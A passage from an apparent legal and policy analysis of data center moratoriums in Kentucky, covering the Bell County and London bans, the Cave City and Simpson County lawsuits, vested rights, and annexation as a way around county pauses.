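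Bell County's moratorium is twice as long as the statute's 12-month limit on interim regulations, and London's is longer still. A developer could argue that the limit applies to both because a temporary ban on a land use is an interim regulation. London could answer that the limit is for places still completing their first plan, whereas the city already had zoning and added the ban to its permanent development ordinance. London's reading seems to fit the statute better, because the 12 months are tied to finishing a plan, but no reported ruling in Kentucky's data center cases addresses the point.

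The limit may be one reason so many Kentucky pauses last a year. WDRB reported that Bullitt County officials planned to rework the comprehensive plan during a 12-month pause, which is close to what the statute describes.

If London's ban is a zoning amendment, KRS 100.211 required the council to refer the proposal to the planning commission, which had to give public notice, hold at least one hearing and make a recommendation within 60 days. Calling the ban an interim rule wouldn't avoid this, because KRS 100.328, in the version at Justia's *Bylaws and procedures*, requires the same procedure for interim rules as for permanent ones.

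London's summary of its ordinance lists the dates of two readings and of publication, but no planning commission hearing. The commission may have held one anyway. If it didn't, a developer could challenge the ban on that ground without having to argue about its length.

A developer could also challenge the extension clause. London's ordinance lets the planning commission extend the ban by up to a year. In the usual process for rezoning land, the commission makes a recommendation and the elected body decides, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Planning and zoning 101 for counties*. A developer could argue that the council can't delegate the decision to extend the ban, which would matter only if the commission extends it in 2028. The council could avoid the dispute by voting on any extension itself.

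### Counties without zoning

Bell County's ability to enforce its pause depends on whether it has planning and zoning, which is unclear from the public record. The Kentucky Association of Counties reports that, as of 2025, 58 of the state's 120 counties had adopted planning and 40 of those also had zoning, which leaves two-thirds of counties without zoning. It doesn't name the counties. Bell County probably has no zoning at the site of Murray's project, because coverage of the project doesn't mention a zoning application or hearing. This is weak evidence, since Murray had no tenant and may not have been ready to apply.

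The possibilities lead to quite different legal positions:

| What Bell County has | Probable basis for a two-year ban |
|---|---|
| No planning | No zoning power yet; the county would have to rely on its other powers |
| Planning but no zoning | Interim rules, but only for 12 months |
| Planning and zoning | An amendment to the zoning rules, after notice and a hearing |

Barren County's attorney, Mike Richardson, told the fiscal court in June that a moratorium without zoning "really has no teeth to it" and that a developer who sued would probably win. Dix reported that Byrd said Rich Ornstein, an attorney with the Kentucky Association of Counties, had confirmed this view.

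Garrard County officials, who reached the same conclusion, had spoken to the same association's lawyers, according to the county's Fiscal Court minutes. The two counties' conclusions may therefore reflect a single legal opinion.

At a July town hall, Barren County resident Brandi Button asked why neighboring counties had found the authority to act if hers had not (Dix, 2026, *Data center concerns dominate first zoning town hall*). Some of those counties may have zoning, and others may not have faced a lawsuit. Rowan County passed a two-year ban without zoning, but no developer was known to want a site there, so nobody had much reason to challenge it. In Bell County, a landowner does have reason to challenge the moratorium.

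Bell County could argue that its ban doesn't depend on zoning. KRS 67.083 also lets counties deal with public nuisances, protect natural resources and regulate commerce. The fiscal court could say the ban protects residents from noise or streams from heavy water use. A judge might still conclude that a countywide ban on one use of land is zoning, and that the county skipped the steps Chapter 100 requires. The argument would be easier to make for a limit on noise than for a ban that covers even quiet data centers.

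Richardson has the same doubts about the Kentucky Resources Council's model ordinance for counties without zoning. In August, he said that much of the model concerns land use, so courts could strike down parts of it for violating Chapter 100 (Dix, 2026, *'Things change'*). Garrard County based its data center ordinance on the model, and magistrates increased the required setback from 1,500 feet to 2,000 at the first reading. If Richardson is right, that ordinance could fail for much the same reason as a moratorium.

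House Bill 937 could have made this clearer. It would have set minimum statewide standards for data center sites and given places without zoning more control over them, but it did not get out of committee in March, Glasgow News 1 reported. Barren County turned to zoning instead. Officials held four town halls over the summer and expected the fiscal court to consider a first reading in the fall. Bell County could do the same during its moratorium, and permanent zoning would give it a much stronger legal basis for regulating data centers.

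Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium for its unincorporated areas by a 3-2 vote in May. After a company sued in federal court, the county repealed the moratorium and adopted approval procedures instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026).

In Hawkins County, Tennessee, which has no zoning code, the company ExoticRidge is challenging a data center ban. It had a state environmental permit and believed it didn't need the county's permission. According to Beacon Center's *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County*, which takes the company's side, the company had only 10 minutes' notice of the proposed ban. Neither this case nor Hill County's is a precedent for Kentucky, which has different statutes. But Hill County's repeal shows that a lawsuit can end a pause before a court decides whether the pause is legal.

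### The lawsuit against Cave City

Cave City's one-year pause is the closest Kentucky test of London's ban, because both cities have zoning and a planning commission. Kentucky Industrial Alliance, which wants to put a data center on about 380 acres there, sued in Barren Circuit Court in June. The company's complaint and later news reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Planning commission backs rules allowing data centers in heavy industrial zones |
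| May 11 | Company files an application; council rejects the rules and votes 4-1 for a moratorium |
| May 18 | First official reading of the moratorium |
| May 20 | Second reading and final vote, also 4-1 |
| June 8 | Company sues over the moratorium |
| June 30 | Company sues over the 2024 annexation of its land |
| August 24 | Parties agree to combine the cases |

Kentucky Industrial Alliance's *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026) mainly argues that the moratorium amended the zoning rules, so the council had to refer it to the planning commission for a public hearing. According to the complaint, the council didn't do this or give the required public notice. The company wants the court to void the moratorium or, failing that, to order the commission to review its project under the earlier rules.

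The company also argues in its complaint that the council made no adequate findings about why the pause was needed and did not tie its length to progress on new rules. The council had just rejected restrictions that would have required data centers to be able to generate at least half their own power and to stand at least 1,000 feet from residential zones. The company says this shows the council could have regulated data centers without banning them.

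Cave City argues that the company never filed a real development plan. The city's lawyers describe the May 11 application as a two-page form without the required plan or engineering drawings, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). They argue that the moratorium therefore didn't block anything the commission could have considered, so the company has no legal injury and no right to sue. The planning commission makes a similar argument. It acknowledges receiving the application and says it won't act on it until the litigation is over.

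The company could lose on this defense without the court deciding whether the moratorium is valid. Other cities want that question settled, and the Kentucky League of Cities is helping pay for Cave City's defense because the case matters to its members statewide. The league argues that cities need time to write rules for land uses they did not foresee.

London seems less open to the complaint about haste. Its council waited four weeks between readings, while Cave City's waited two days, and London's leaders gave a reason for the pause. But they have not published a work schedule, so a developer could still argue that the two-year length isn't tied to progress on new rules. Bell County is open to the same criticism. Starting to draft the rules now would give either government a better answer in court and a better chance of finishing on time.

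The second lawsuit could make the first unnecessary. According to *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation tied to proposed data center* (Wilson, 2026), the company argues that Cave City's 2024 annexation of about 245 acres was improper because the land surrounded a cemetery of about 0.09 acres whose separate owner had not consented. If a judge voids the annexation, most of the site will be in unincorporated Barren County, where the city's moratorium does not apply. The county attorney believes a county moratorium would be unenforceable until there is zoning.

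In *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated*, Brown (2026) reports that Circuit Judge John T. Alexander agreed to take up the annexation first. The company was still seeking a preliminary injunction to suspend the moratorium while the case continued. Alexander scheduled another court date for November 23 but said it would not be a major hearing. No ruling on the annexation or the moratorium has been reported.

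By November 23, a little over half of Cave City's one-year pause had passed. A slow lawsuit helps a city with a short pause, because the pause can end before the judge rules. Two-year bans give developers more reason to sue, because a win after one year would still end the ban a year early.

Judges elsewhere have recently ruled against some challengers. One denied an injunction against the moratorium in Greene County, Missouri (Drew, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*). In Tennessee, a federal judge largely dismissed a suit by the developer DC BLOX over Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). The judge did so partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming, but the dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can try again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's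 Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). These decisions suggest that a developer can't count on quick relief, but they don't establish that moratoriums are legal in Kentucky.

### When existing plans are protected

Even a valid moratorium may not apply to a project that is far enough along. A developer can sometimes gain a vested right to finish a project, which lets it build under the rules in force when it committed to the project. States differ on the details, but courts commonly look for a valid permit and substantial construction or spending by a developer who relied on that permit in good faith. Buying land in the hope of building usually isn't enough.

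Kentucky Industrial Alliance says it has a vested right because it took on substantial liability, citing a 1972 Kentucky case, *Perkins v. Joint City-County Planning Commission*. It had spent $2 million on an additional 75.8 acres to secure an option agreement with a data center developer, and $2,655 on filing fees. Cave City replies that land purchases, an option and fees can't create a vested right without a valid development plan. The company's spending was considerable, but its lack of approval to build is probably the weakest part of its claim.

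Murray's position is similar in some ways. He had cleared land before the vote, and if the utility's Pineville project is his, someone had also signed a reimbursement agreement for it by late July. He has no known permit or signed tenant. If Bell County has no zoning, he could argue that he needed no local zoning permit and had done all the law required before starting work. The county could answer that clearing brush falls far short of building a data center and could serve many other projects.

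Murray would also have to be careful about how he described the work. He would want to say that the clearing before July 2 was for a data center so he could claim a vested right, but that it was for something else so he could keep clearing during the ban. Anything he spent after the vote would probably do little for that claim, because he could no longer say he was relying on the old rules.

No publicly known project in London has a claim of this kind. A developer who quietly bought land there before August 3 might try to make one, but would face the same objections as the company in Cave City unless London had already issued a permit.

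### The lawsuit against Simpson County

The other Kentucky case challenges a permit rule, not a moratorium. TenKey LandCo wants to build a data center with its own gas-fired power plant on about 200 acres in Franklin, the seat of Simpson County. In December 2025 the fiscal court limited data centers to heavy industrial zones and required a conditional use permit for each one. TenKey sued on January 20, arguing that the county can't impose zoning rules inside Franklin, which has its own planning commission, according to WKMS's *Data center developer sues Simpson County government over land use ordinance* (2026).

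Simpson County says its land use rules apply to everyone within its borders, including people in Franklin. It also argues that TenKey has not suffered an injury that would let it sue, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Simpson Fiscal Court answers data center lawsuit* (2026).

The county also asked the judge to pause the case while its planning commission considered putting the same limits into the county zoning regulations. The county argued that if the fiscal court then adopted the limits, TenKey would have to follow them even if the December ordinance was invalid. Similarly, if a court found a mistake in how London passed its ban, the council could send the measure to the planning commission, hold the hearing and pass it again. Bell County's ban would be harder to fix if the problem was a lack of zoning.

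In May, Circuit Judge Mark Thurmond denied TenKey's request to disqualify the county's lawyers. He also denied the county's request for a pause, calling it moot because the ordinance had changed, according to WNKY's *Judge denies key procedural motions in Simpson County data center lawsuit*. The case was still pending on October 22, nine months after TenKey filed it, and no decision has been reported on whether the county can regulate land in Franklin.

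Meanwhile, Franklin's planning commission approved a preliminary development plan for the project in March, and a citizens group sued over the approval in April. Niemeyer (2026) reports in *A Kentucky law meant to increase housing* that TenKey wants the judge to dismiss that suit under a 2025 state law, House Bill 321. The law allows only people who own property in the same type of zone as the project to challenge zoning decisions. The group argues that this limit is unconstitutional. At a hearing on August 24, Thurmond said he had a "pretty good idea" of how he would rule on the efforts to dismiss the lawsuits, but wanted to look further into some issues. He planned another hearing for October.

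This could affect neighbors in London and Bell County after the moratoriums end. If Bell County adopted zoning and approved a data center in an industrial zone, a family next door in a residential or agricultural zone might have no right under that law to challenge the decision. Zoning would help the county defend its rules but make it harder for some residents to enforce them. The county could partly make up for this by requiring hearings and setting strict limits before it approves any data center.

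### Where a pause stops

A developer might get around a county's pause by having a city annex the land. In Mercer County, Panattoni Data Centers wants the city of Burgin to annex farmland for a data center that could use up to 1.3 gigawatts, and Burgin has no planning or zoning body, according to Niemeyer (2026), in *A county's data center moratorium doesn't include a small city considering huge project*. Annexation would take the land out of the county's moratorium without making it subject to any city zoning rules.

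The annexation would double Burgin's size. WKMS reported that the city council voted 3-2 in July to give the ordinance its first reading, but Niemeyer said the attempt to advance it failed. Either way, the council had not annexed the land by August 11, when the county passed its moratorium. The developer had submitted a new petition by then but asked the interim mayor, Joe Monroe, to leave it off that evening's agenda. Monroe said he hadn't seen a full plan for the data center, because the developer intended to prepare drawings only after annexation.

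At the end of September, Mercer County officials rejected rules that would have allowed data centers beside a coal-fired power plant (Niemeyer, 2026, *Mercer County officials reject regulations to allow data centers next to coal-fired power plant*). Neither that vote nor the moratorium stops Burgin from allowing data centers on land it annexes. To prevent that, Burgin would have to adopt its own restrictions or refuse the annexation. Bullitt County's pause also leaves out the cities, but county officials expected most of them to pass matching measures.

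It is unclear whether Bell County's moratorium applies in the cities of Pineville and Middlesboro. Under KRS 67.083, a county ordinance that carries penalties is generally enforceable throughout the county, unless another statute provides otherwise or a city has an ordinance on the same subject that is at least as strict. If the moratorium carries a penalty, the county could argue that it covers both cities. A developer could reply that the moratorium is really a zoning rule and that cities decide their own zoning. TenKey and Simpson County are in a similar dispute, and a ruling there could give Bell County some guidance, though it wouldn't bind a judge in another circuit.

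There are no reports of a moratorium in Pineville or Middlesboro. If the county's ban doesn't apply in those cities, a developer could look for land in either one or ask one of them to annex a site. Annexing Murray's property would be difficult unless it is close enough to a city to qualify, and no one has publicly proposed it. Both cities could remove the uncertainty by passing their own pauses, as Bullitt County officials expected the cities there to do.

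London has the opposite problem. No moratorium has been reported in the rest of Laurel County, so a developer could avoid the city's moratorium by building just outside the city line, even if London residents would hear the fans.
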